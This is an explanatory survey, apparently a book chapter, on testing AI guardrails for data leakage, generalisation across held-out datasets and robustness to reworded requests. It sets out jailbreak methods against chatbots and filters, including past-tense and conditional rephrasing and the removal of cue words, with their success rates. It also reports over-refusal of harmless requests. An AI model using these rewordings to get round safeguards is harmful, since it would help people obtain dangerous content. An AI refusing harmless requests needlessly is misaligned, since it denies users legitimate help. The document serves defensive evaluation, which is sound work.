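Searching the training data for test items can reveal a leak, but usually only the developer can do this. Górski and colleagues checked six public Polish tests against their training data and found 899 of PL-Guard's 900 items, because they had used that test set as a training source. Their guardrail's F1 for unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, with false alarms on 1% of safe text. On another test, which had no exact matches in the training data, F1 was 0.562 and false alarms rose to 36%. The second test is machine-translated and uses a different taxonomy, so leakage doesn't explain the whole difference, but the 0.997 is worthless as evidence and the team excluded it.

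Exact matching misses near-copies, so some developers look for shared runs of words instead. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports no shared ten-word run between its guardrail's training data and two agent benchmarks. This makes verbatim copying unlikely but does not rule out paraphrases or translations. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1% of a Russian injection test overlapped their training data. The same search found 0.07% overlap for the English version, even though it consists of translations of the same items.

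Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one such copy of every problem in one coding benchmark. They then applied several AI developers' published filtering methods to these copies, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

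Embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning, can find more duplicates. *StepGuard* (2026) used them to find the training example nearest to each test instruction, and at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90. But a low score doesn't rule out duplicates. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, 60–85% of the pairs above 0.8 were real duplicates. The two teams used different embedding models, so their cut-offs aren't comparable, and a tester should have someone read the closest pairs instead of relying on a cut-off.

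If a search finds overlap, the natural next step is to remove the affected items and score the rest. Oblakov and colleagues did so for the English benchmark Aegis 2.0, where 21.3% of the test prompts overlapped their training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. That looks reassuring, and the copied items weren't easier for their model than the others.

However, a leak can also raise scores on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Removing the leaked half and rescoring would not have revealed the inflation. Scores on a related benchmark from another source stayed flat, although the model was already close to guessing on it. These experiments concern reasoning and code, and guardrails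 may behave differently. Even so, a stable score after leaked items are removed is not enough to show that the remaining scores are unaffected by the leak.

### Using release dates and other models

A tester without access to the training data can use older guardrails as controls, much as Zhang and colleagues did with older language models. A guardrail released before a public benchmark can't have been trained on it. If it does equally well on the public and new prompts, the new ones are probably no harder, and a newer guardrail's lower score on them points to leakage or tuning. If the older guardrail also scores lower on the new prompts, they are probably harder or different in kind.

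A benchmark can include prompts older than itself, and the age of the prompts is what matters. Neves and colleagues call JailbreakBench unseen because it was released after the detector they tested. But 45% of its harmful requests come from earlier sets, so its release date alone is weak evidence that they were unseen.

*ConStat* (2024) turns the comparison with other models into a statistical test. It fits a curve to the scores of reference models on two benchmarks, then uses it to predict a model's score on the public benchmark from its score on the other. A model that does much better on the public benchmark than predicted is suspect. The method needs a good range of reference models, since the curve can overfit with only five.

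In Young's case, leakage could at most explain why Qwen3Guard did so well on the public prompts, not why detection on the new ones was as low as 29–36%. Even the best guardrail detected only 25% of the 28 new prompts with a corporate framing. That suggests the prompts were unlike anything the designers had prepared for, or that many fell outside the guardrails' policies.

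## Hold out whole datasets

Writing new prompts is slow, but a developer can learn something similar from existing datasets. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer trains the classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Developers more commonly pool the datasets, shuffle the prompts and set aside a random share for testing. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing, which tends to make the score too high.

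### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Suppose a developer has three datasets of 1,000 prompts each. Dataset A has only harmful one-line commands. Dataset B has only harmless office emails. Dataset C comes from a customer chat service, and half of its prompts are harmful. The developer shuffles all 3,000 prompts, trains on 2,400 and tests on the other 600.

A classifier could do well on this test without detecting harm, just by recognising where each prompt came from and scoring prompts from A as 1, B as 0 and C as 0.5. The test has about 300 harmful prompts (200 from A, 100 from C) and 300 harmless ones (200 from B, 100 from C), which makes 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The classifier would rank 80,000 pairs correctly and tie on the 10,000 in which both prompts come from C. Its AUC would be (80,000 + 0.5 × 10,000) / 90,000, or 0.944.

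The classifier would do far worse on a dataset left out of its training. Trained without C, it cannot rank C's prompts, so its AUC on them is 0.5. Without A, three quarters of the training prompts are harmless. If the classifier assigns anything unfamiliar to the more common class, it misses every harmful request in A. Without B, three quarters of the training prompts are harmful, so under the same assumption it flags every email in B.

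In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much the same in real data. They trained classifiers on seven language models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Each classifier's training data combined one dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on a random fifth of the same data. On HarmBench, which was new to all the classifiers, they detected 0–30.5% of the harmful requests. They correctly labelled 79–95% of harmless prompts from a new source, so they mostly labelled unfamiliar prompts harmless, whatever the prompts asked for.

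Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the random splits, so vocabulary alone can separate most of these datasets. The team also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The activation classifiers still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o changed the sentence structure as well, the classifiers labelled 83–100% correctly. This is weak evidence that they had picked up on the content, because labelling everything unfamiliar as harmless would produce the same result.

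### How to run the test

1. Collect K datasets, D₁ to D_K, and convert their labels to a common scheme. Merge datasets that have the same origin, and remove duplicates.
2. Set D₁ aside and train on the others. Make all other choices, such as the threshold, on the others too.
3. Measure the classifier's performance on D₁.
4. Return D₁ to the pool and repeat the process for D₂, and so on up to D_K.
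5. Report each result separately, next to the score from a random split of the same dataset.

In symbols, the result for dataset Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and Metric is any measure that suits the data, such as accuracy or the detection rate.

AUC can't be computed separately on many of the held-out datasets, because it needs both harmful and harmless prompts and they have only one kind. Fomin pools the scores from all K rounds and computes a single AUC, but those scores come from K different classifiers. A score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another, so the pooled AUC can be low even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), compares each dataset's harmful prompts with the same pool of harmless ones. This gives every dataset with harmful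 prompts its own AUC, though differences in scale between the rounds can still distort it.

### Results on 18 datasets

Fomin's test, from February 2026, used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression on activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Fomin compared its leave-one-dataset-out results with cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts into five random parts and tests on each part in turn:

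| Model supplying the activations | AUC, random splits | AUC, datasets left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUC of 0.910 on left-out datasets, so size alone did not solve the problem. For at least three of the four models in the table, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by comparing results on the left-out datasets, so even the left-out results probably overstate performance a little.

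Six of the datasets have official test sets, and for Llama-3.1-8B the gap varies widely among them:

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (injections and jailbreaks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
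| deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its margin of error, about 7 points, is larger than its gap. Mosscap was the only dataset devoted to password extraction, so leaving it out removed most examples of that threat from training. Some of Mosscap's 20-point gap comes from this lack of examples, which would hurt even a classifier that had not learned to recognise datasets.

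The classifier detected 42.8% of HarmBench, the lowest rate for any left-out dataset, and 90.8% of AdvBench. HarmBench has no official test set in this comparison. Half of its 400 text requests concern copyright or come with a passage of context. A classifier that missed all of those and caught 86% of the rest would score about 43%. A buyer who isn't worried about copyright should ask for the detection rate on each type of request before rejecting a classifier over the 42.8%.

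Using activations from a different position in the prompt raised detection on HarmBench to 65.0%, but lowered it on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, from 71.4% to 29.1%. The choice of model had an even larger effect on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, where detection was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. An average over many datasets is a poor guide when results on individual datasets vary this much.

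Eleven of the 17 datasets in the final comparison (Fomin merged two) contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, like A and B in the toy case. These datasets explain only part of the problem. In five datasets with a reasonable mix of both, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the classifier had not trained on the dataset being tested. Duplicates probably made this gap look smaller than it is. Fomin found 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so copies of some left-out prompts stayed in the training data.

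### Did the classifiers recognise the datasets?

Fomin looked for direct evidence by training another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets.

That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number corresponds to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. This makes it easier to examine what a safety classifier depends on.

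To find features tied to particular datasets, Fomin calculates a retention score:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, and 1.9, 1.6 and 0.06 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.03, so its retention is 0.03, the smallest of the three. Nearly all of its weight depends on the third dataset. One feature in Fomin's classifier had a retention this low because of the jayavibhav dataset.

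Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. Llama's share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Using more datasets can also raise the share, because each one gives a feature another chance to fall below the cut-off.

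Eight of Llama's 14 shortcut features did little to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so they mainly helped identify a prompt's source. The other six were clearly more common in harmful prompts, but much of their weight still came from particular datasets. A developer who only checked whether each feature separates the two classes would have missed those six.

Fomin's next experiment gives little support for the idea that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC on mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information. That is plausible, since a classifier with thousands of overlapping features is unlikely to depend on 14 of them, but removing them would also have had little effect if the shortcuts had never mattered much.

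Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. All but the last used Llama-3.1-8B:

| Remedy | Change on left-out data (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
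| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, so better versions may exist. The second remedy's failure is the most informative. It raised results by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered them by 34.4 on InjecAgent, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference overall. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that helps detect attacks. This makes sense for injections in tool outputs, which arrive in a distinctive format, so a classifier that ignored the format might lose a useful clue.

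A later method had somewhat more success. David and Fomin add a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify it, and use the activations at the end of that instruction. Across nine left-out datasets with harmful prompts, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Llama, the AUC on HarmBench rose from 0.809 to 0.911. The average rose almost as much when the model was asked to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim to have closed the gap, and they didn't run the random splits that would show how much of it remains.

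### Leaving out more, or less, than a dataset

The training data often includes a dataset similar to the one left out, so Fomin ran a stricter test that left out an entire category of prompts at a time. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench were now both missing from training. Accuracy on jailbreaks, indirect injections and harmless prompts fell by less than 4 further points. On LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other indirect injections were also left out, so training on related data can sometimes lower accuracy.

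Leaving out a dataset better tests how a defense handles a kind of threat it was trained on when that threat comes from a new source, while leaving out a category better tests how it handles a kind that nobody has collected examples of yet. An email agent will probably face both kinds of threat.

A developer can go further and hold out a whole taxonomy, by removing every dataset labelled under one list of harms from the training data and then testing on those datasets. This is similar to a buyer applying a guardrail to their own policy. But some errors will be failures to recognise a harm and others will come from differences in what the two policies count as harmful, so reviewers have to separate them.

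Some tests hold out too little data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. Each round of the test leaves one of four attack families out of training, and the detector catches 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing are drawn at random from the same pool. A detector could therefore get a near-perfect score by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else.

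*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests the same kind of classifier on new attack templates and on a separate dataset. The classifier caught every attack built from templates missing from its training data, and its accuracy was 97.6%, about the same as on familiar templates. On deepset, a public dataset with human-written prompts, it caught fewer than half of the injections. New templates from the same researchers were evidently a much easier test than prompts from other people.

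A classifier trained on deepset's own training data caught 98.3% of those injections. That detection rate alone can't establish the benefit of training on the right source, because a classifier that flags nearly everything, as the Deepset detector did in Fomin's comparison, will catch nearly every injection.

### Fine-tuned guardrails

Fomin's main classifiers are simple models on top of activations, whereas most guardrails are language models that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further for the task. An IBM team tested fine-tuned models in February 2025. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on unused prompts from those datasets and on nine other datasets. They also ran existing guardrails on both sets. In this table, the first four rows are the team's own classifiers, and the false-positive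 rates follow from the published precision and detection rates:

| | Detection, 18 datasets | Detection, 9 new datasets | False positives, 18 datasets | False positives, 9 new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 39.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
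| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

All four of the team's classifiers caught a smaller share of harmful prompts on the new datasets, but DeBERTa's detection rate fell by only 5 points. Its precision fell much further, from 97.8% to 53.3%. Part of that drop comes from the mix of prompts, because 16% of the first set is harmful and only 3.5% of the new datasets. If DeBERTa's false-positive rate had stayed at 0.4%, its precision on the new datasets would still have been about 89%. The rest comes from a sevenfold rise in the false-positive rate.

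The existing guardrails are useful controls because the team's split played no part in their training. Their false-positive rates also rose, by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, so the harmless prompts in the second set are probably harder to classify. That explains some of DeBERTa's rise but not all of it. The harmful prompts don't seem to be uniformly harder, because Llama Guard 2 detected fewer of them, ProtectAI many more and Granite Guardian slightly more.

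Zizzo and colleagues used a single fixed split, unlike Fomin, and their second set has only 376 harmful prompts. A different choice of nine datasets could have given a different result. They offer two explanations for how well their small classifiers compared with large guardrails. Public datasets may represent jailbreaks well enough that small models suffice, or large guardrails may generalise better but public datasets are too narrow to show it.

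Two studies from 2026 found larger drops. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, fine-tuned two small language models on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, then tested them on HarmBench requests mixed with harmless instructions. AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.868 for RoBERTa and from 0.986 to 0.854 for DeBERTa. They trained on only 694 prompts, so a commercial guardrail might lose less. On another new test set, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain attack-like words, a simple word-frequency classifier had a higher F1 than either model. A developer who compared models on a single held-out dataset could easily choose the wrong one.

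The second study used guardrails of a more typical size. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset at a time and tested each version on all three. These are the F1 scores with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Test set | Trained on Aegis 2.0 | Trained on WildGuardMix | Trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
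| Aegis 2.0 | 83.9 | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 88.0 | 70.3 |
| ToxicChat | 71.5 | 71.9 | 81.3 |

Each row uses the same test prompts, so the share of harmful prompts can't explain the differences within it. Training on another dataset lowered the score by 2 to 18 points. The smallest losses were between Aegis and WildGuardMix, which both draw on Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations. ToxicChat consists of real users' prompts to a chatbot, which may be why transfer to and from it is worse. The three datasets also have different policies on what to block, which accounts for some of the loss.

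Islam and colleagues' method trains the guardrail to argue that a prompt is safe, then that it is unsafe, before deciding. The method raised F1 on Aegis from 73.7 to 80.1 when the guardrail was trained on ToxicChat, but lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 71.9 to 68.8 when it was trained on WildGuardMix. They also point out that a rival, GuardReasoner, was trained on data from all three sources, so its scores on these tests, as high as 89.0, don't measure transfer.

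An early version of GuardNet, by Neves and colleagues, also did well on data like its own but had an F1 of 0.46 on deepset, so they added more varied sources. More variety may not be enough for agents. When *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compared transfer between four injection datasets, the long records of agent runs in AgentDojo were the hardest to transfer to.

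### Choosing the datasets

The result of a leave-one-dataset-out test depends heavily on which datasets are in the collection. If they resemble each other, the test will understate how much performance the defense loses in real use. If they resemble nothing the defense will encounter, the test could understate or overstate that loss. Fomin recommends datasets that differ in both format and type of attack. Developers should also group datasets that draw on the same sources and leave out each group as a whole. JailbreakBench reuses some of AdvBench's requests, so a developer who leaves out AdvBench but trains on JailbreakBench is still training on part of AdvBench.

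Each round takes minutes with logistic regression, but fine-tuning a large guardrail 17 times may also be too expensive. A fixed split like the IBM team's is cheaper, and a developer can make it more informative by running other companies' guardrails on both halves.

A buyer usually can't retrain a guardrail, but they can ask the developer for results on each left-out dataset. They can also read the list of training sources and test the guardrail on a dataset that is neither on the list nor derived from anything on it. If the developer won't disclose the sources, the buyer is better off testing with privately written prompts.

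Testing on even a well-chosen collection of datasets can't measure how well a defense handles attackers who adapt to it. The prompts in a held-out dataset are new to the classifier, but nobody wrote them to get past it. LLMail comes closest, because its emails come from a contest in which attackers adapted to other defenses. Attackers who can see how the defense being tested responds may do considerably better.

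## Reword the same request

A low score on a held-out dataset doesn't show whether a new subject, style or policy caused it. A rewording test varies only the wording, by making the same request in two ways and checking whether the defense gives the same verdict. If a chatbot reliably declines one version and answers the other, its refusal depends on something other than what the user wants.

### How to run a paired test

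The tester writes a second version of each harmful request, changing only one feature, such as the tense or a single word. A harmless example is "How do people bake sourdough?" and "How did people bake sourdough?" If the tester changes several features together, nobody can tell which one mattered.

Judges who haven't seen the defense's verdicts then confirm that a good answer to one version would also satisfy someone who asked the other. This can be hard because a reworded request may be ambiguous. The second sourdough question could be about history, so a person who wanted a recipe might get an account of medieval ovens.

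The test also needs two controls. The first is a set of harmless requests, reworded in the same way. If the defense stops refusing those too, the rewording has made it more permissive in general, not just worse at spotting harm. The second is a trivial rewording that should change nothing. Chatbots' answers vary between runs, so if the tester starts with requests the model refused once, some refusals will disappear on the second run whatever the wording.

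Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests in the original wording and 25 after rewording. Looking at the pairs, 20 requests went from refused to answered, 5 went the other way and 75 didn't change. If the wording made no difference, each of the 25 changed pairs would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 is then

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(25, k) / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.004

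so chance is a poor explanation. This is McNemar's exact test, and it uses only the pairs that changed.

### The past-tense study

The best-known rewording test dates from July 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful. These are the attack success rates for five of their eight models, with GPT-4 as the judge except in the last column:

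| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, judged by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

R2D2 is the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, and that training did little against a change of tense.

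The 88% success rate for GPT-4o overstates the effect of the tense because it also reflects the number of tries. The rate with one try was 57%, which is a fairer comparison with the 1%. Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counted 2% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one such error in 20 tries 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). This may partly explain why the two judges' results differ by 23 points.

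Rewording worked much more easily on some requests than on others. If every request had a 57% chance of succeeding on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 20 tries, but 12 never did. In most models, rewording succeeded on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It succeeded less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which alone often produce a refusal.

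They also tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. With GPT-4 as the judge, past-tense requests succeeded 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rate was 50% on both. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much. OpenAI's input filter for these models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so the rewording weakened the filter as well as refusal training.

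### Training on the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They trained it on 394 rewordings of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations in different proportions, and tested it on the other 50. They measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

| Share of refusal examples in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
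|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had not seen, so the weakness was easy to fix once somebody knew about it. Removing it completely, however, made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mix looks like the best compromise, although its 24% result comes from 50 test requests and has a margin of error of about 12 points. The comparison covers only direct and past-tense requests, so it doesn't show whether the model became more resistant to other rewordings.

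### Other kinds of sentence

The 2024 study turned JailbreakBench's commands into past-tense questions, which changed both the tense and the sentence type. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rewriting the 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless partners in seven other forms, including questions in the present, past and future.

They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, allowing ten tries per request. In every model, conditional sentences worked better than the past tense or any other form tested, with attack success rates 15 to 71 points higher than for commands. Larger models were not consistently safer, and in three of the eight model families the increase over commands was greater for the larger model.

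For a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, Klerings and colleagues also published the counts for harmless requests:

| Form of the request | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 21 | 13 |
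| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Most of the difference between commands and past-tense questions comes from phrasing the request as a question. Present-tense questions got 11 harmful answers, and switching to the past tense added only 6.

The model refused every harmful command and did badly on harmful conditionals, but it also refused a quarter of the harmless commands and only 8% of the harmless conditionals. Counting both kinds of error, it made 25 mistakes on commands, 32 on conditionals and 18 on passive questions. Testing only harmful requests would therefore overstate the gap between commands and conditionals. Much of the rewording's effect was to make the model more willing to answer any request, harmful or harmless.

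### Paraphrases and guardrails

Rewording can change guardrails' verdicts too. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guardrails from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families on paraphrased chatbot answers instead of paraphrased user requests. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and discarded those it judged to have a different meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed the guardrail's verdict.

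Paraphrasing flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of the answers that a guardrail had confidently rated safe, compared with 36–75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. The second range is probably based on very few answers, since the percentages match fractions such as 5 of 14 and 3 of 4. The flip rate also rises with the number of paraphrases per answer. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would flip 40% of the time.

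Unusual styles caused many more false alarms. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the flip rate for confidently safe answers rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 0.06% to 18.9% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. They then trained the guardrails to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. This reduced flips on ordinary paraphrases, but the rates for confidently safe answers in the unusual styles rose further, to 10.0% and 26.9%.

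One of their examples shows how hard it is to reword a sentence without changing its meaning. A guardrail gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The second sentence implies that the user asked for something unsafe, so the two aren't exact paraphrases. But both are refusals, so a guardrail that checks answers should pass both.

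### Cue words in the public datasets

Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-duplicates, so a model could do well on it by reacting to a few stock phrases. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of the requests were near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.95. For their experiments, they kept one request from each group of near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207.

They call words and phrases that openly signal harm "triggering cues". To find out how much refusals depend on them, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without its cues while keeping the harmful aim and the details. These are the mean attack success rates for ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model:

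| Test set | Requests | Original wording | Cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (standard requests) | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

StrongREJECT was not used to develop the method, so the effect isn't limited to the first two sets. After the rewriting, every model's success rate was at least 70% on all three sets.

The rewriting may have changed the requests' meaning as well as their wording. Where a real person or institution served as a cue, GPT-5.1 could move the request to a fictional setting, such as a game. That may make it a different request, because a model can reasonably answer some questions about fiction that it should decline about real life.

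Golchin and Wetter tried to deal with this through their judge, which was also GPT-5.1. It rated each answer against the original harmful aim, once for harm and once for whether the details would work in the real world. An attack counted only if it passed both ratings. On a sample of 100 answers, the judge's ratings matched the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on harm and 94% on practicality.

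This is strong evidence that the models did more than write harmless stories. Even if every disagreement about harm were a wrongly counted success, the success rates would fall by only about 10 points. The evidence on practicality is weaker. On average, the judge labelled 98–100% of the unsafe answers practical, so the sample can have contained few that it labelled impractical, and high agreement doesn't show that it would identify an impractical answer. The experts agreed with each other only 77% of the time.

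The judge's verdicts cannot show whether the cue words caused the original refusals. Golchin and Wetter don't report separate results for neutral wording and fictional settings, and they didn't rewrite harmless requests for comparison. Their results are good evidence that disguised requests often succeed, but weaker evidence that models refuse mainly because of particular words.

### Changing a single word

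Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (November 2026) isolate the words much better in *Which Words a Model Fears* by replacing one word in a prompt with a neutral synonym and leaving the rest alone. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and collected ten answers to each version. Two language models, but no people, checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

On harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, replacing the most influential word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, so random variation between runs explains little of the effect. On harmful prompts, the same change lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points, but the harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the prompts that were no longer refused still did not produce harmful answers.

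These effects are real but far smaller than the 69- to 85-point increases in Golchin and Wetter's experiments. The models and prompts differ, and a single swap leaves other cues in place. Still, the gap suggests that much of the larger effect came from rewriting the whole request or moving it to a fictional setting.

For a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no neutral synonym that kept the meaning. In those cases the word is almost inseparable from the harm, so a model that reacts to the word is also reacting to what the user wants.

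Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused a set of harmless prompts, but appending one of ten strongly negative words raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than appending neutral words did. However, in 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the word as part of the request, so the addition may have changed the request's apparent meaning.

### A child-safety test where the meaning changed

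In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) looked for the same dependence on cue words in child safety. They told six models that the user was a teenager, then compared their answers to 75 ordinary requests for film and television recommendations and 43 requests that openly involved drugs, alcohol or sex. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable answers to 80% of the ordinary requests and none of the others. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 58.7% and 4.7%.

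These requests differ, and responses to them can fail in different ways. The judge counted any recommendation of an adult-rated title as unsuitable, so many of the failures on ordinary requests are probably mild.

Misra and colleagues therefore ran a paired test, replacing an ordinary adjective such as "popular" in each recommendation request with one that suggests adult content. Their two main cue words lowered the share of unsuitable answers by 15 to 57 percentage points in five models, largely because the models refused more often. In Claude Haiku 4.5, one cue word changed 23 answers from unsuitable to suitable and 12 from suitable to unsuitable, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). In Gemini 3 Flash, the share of unsuitable answers rose from 33% to more than 90%.

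Gemini may simply have supplied adult films because the user asked for them. The team acknowledges that the cue words may change the meaning of a request. A list of films for teenagers would suit both requests in a pair, but the two are not paraphrases. Most models were more careful when a teenager openly asked for adult content, which isn't surprising. Their poor results on the ordinary requests are more concerning, because nothing in the wording drew attention to the user's age.

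### Changing what the user asks for

A rewording can also change the kind of request. Jordan (September 2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, rewrote 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan calculates that about 29 would have passed if the rewriting had made no difference.

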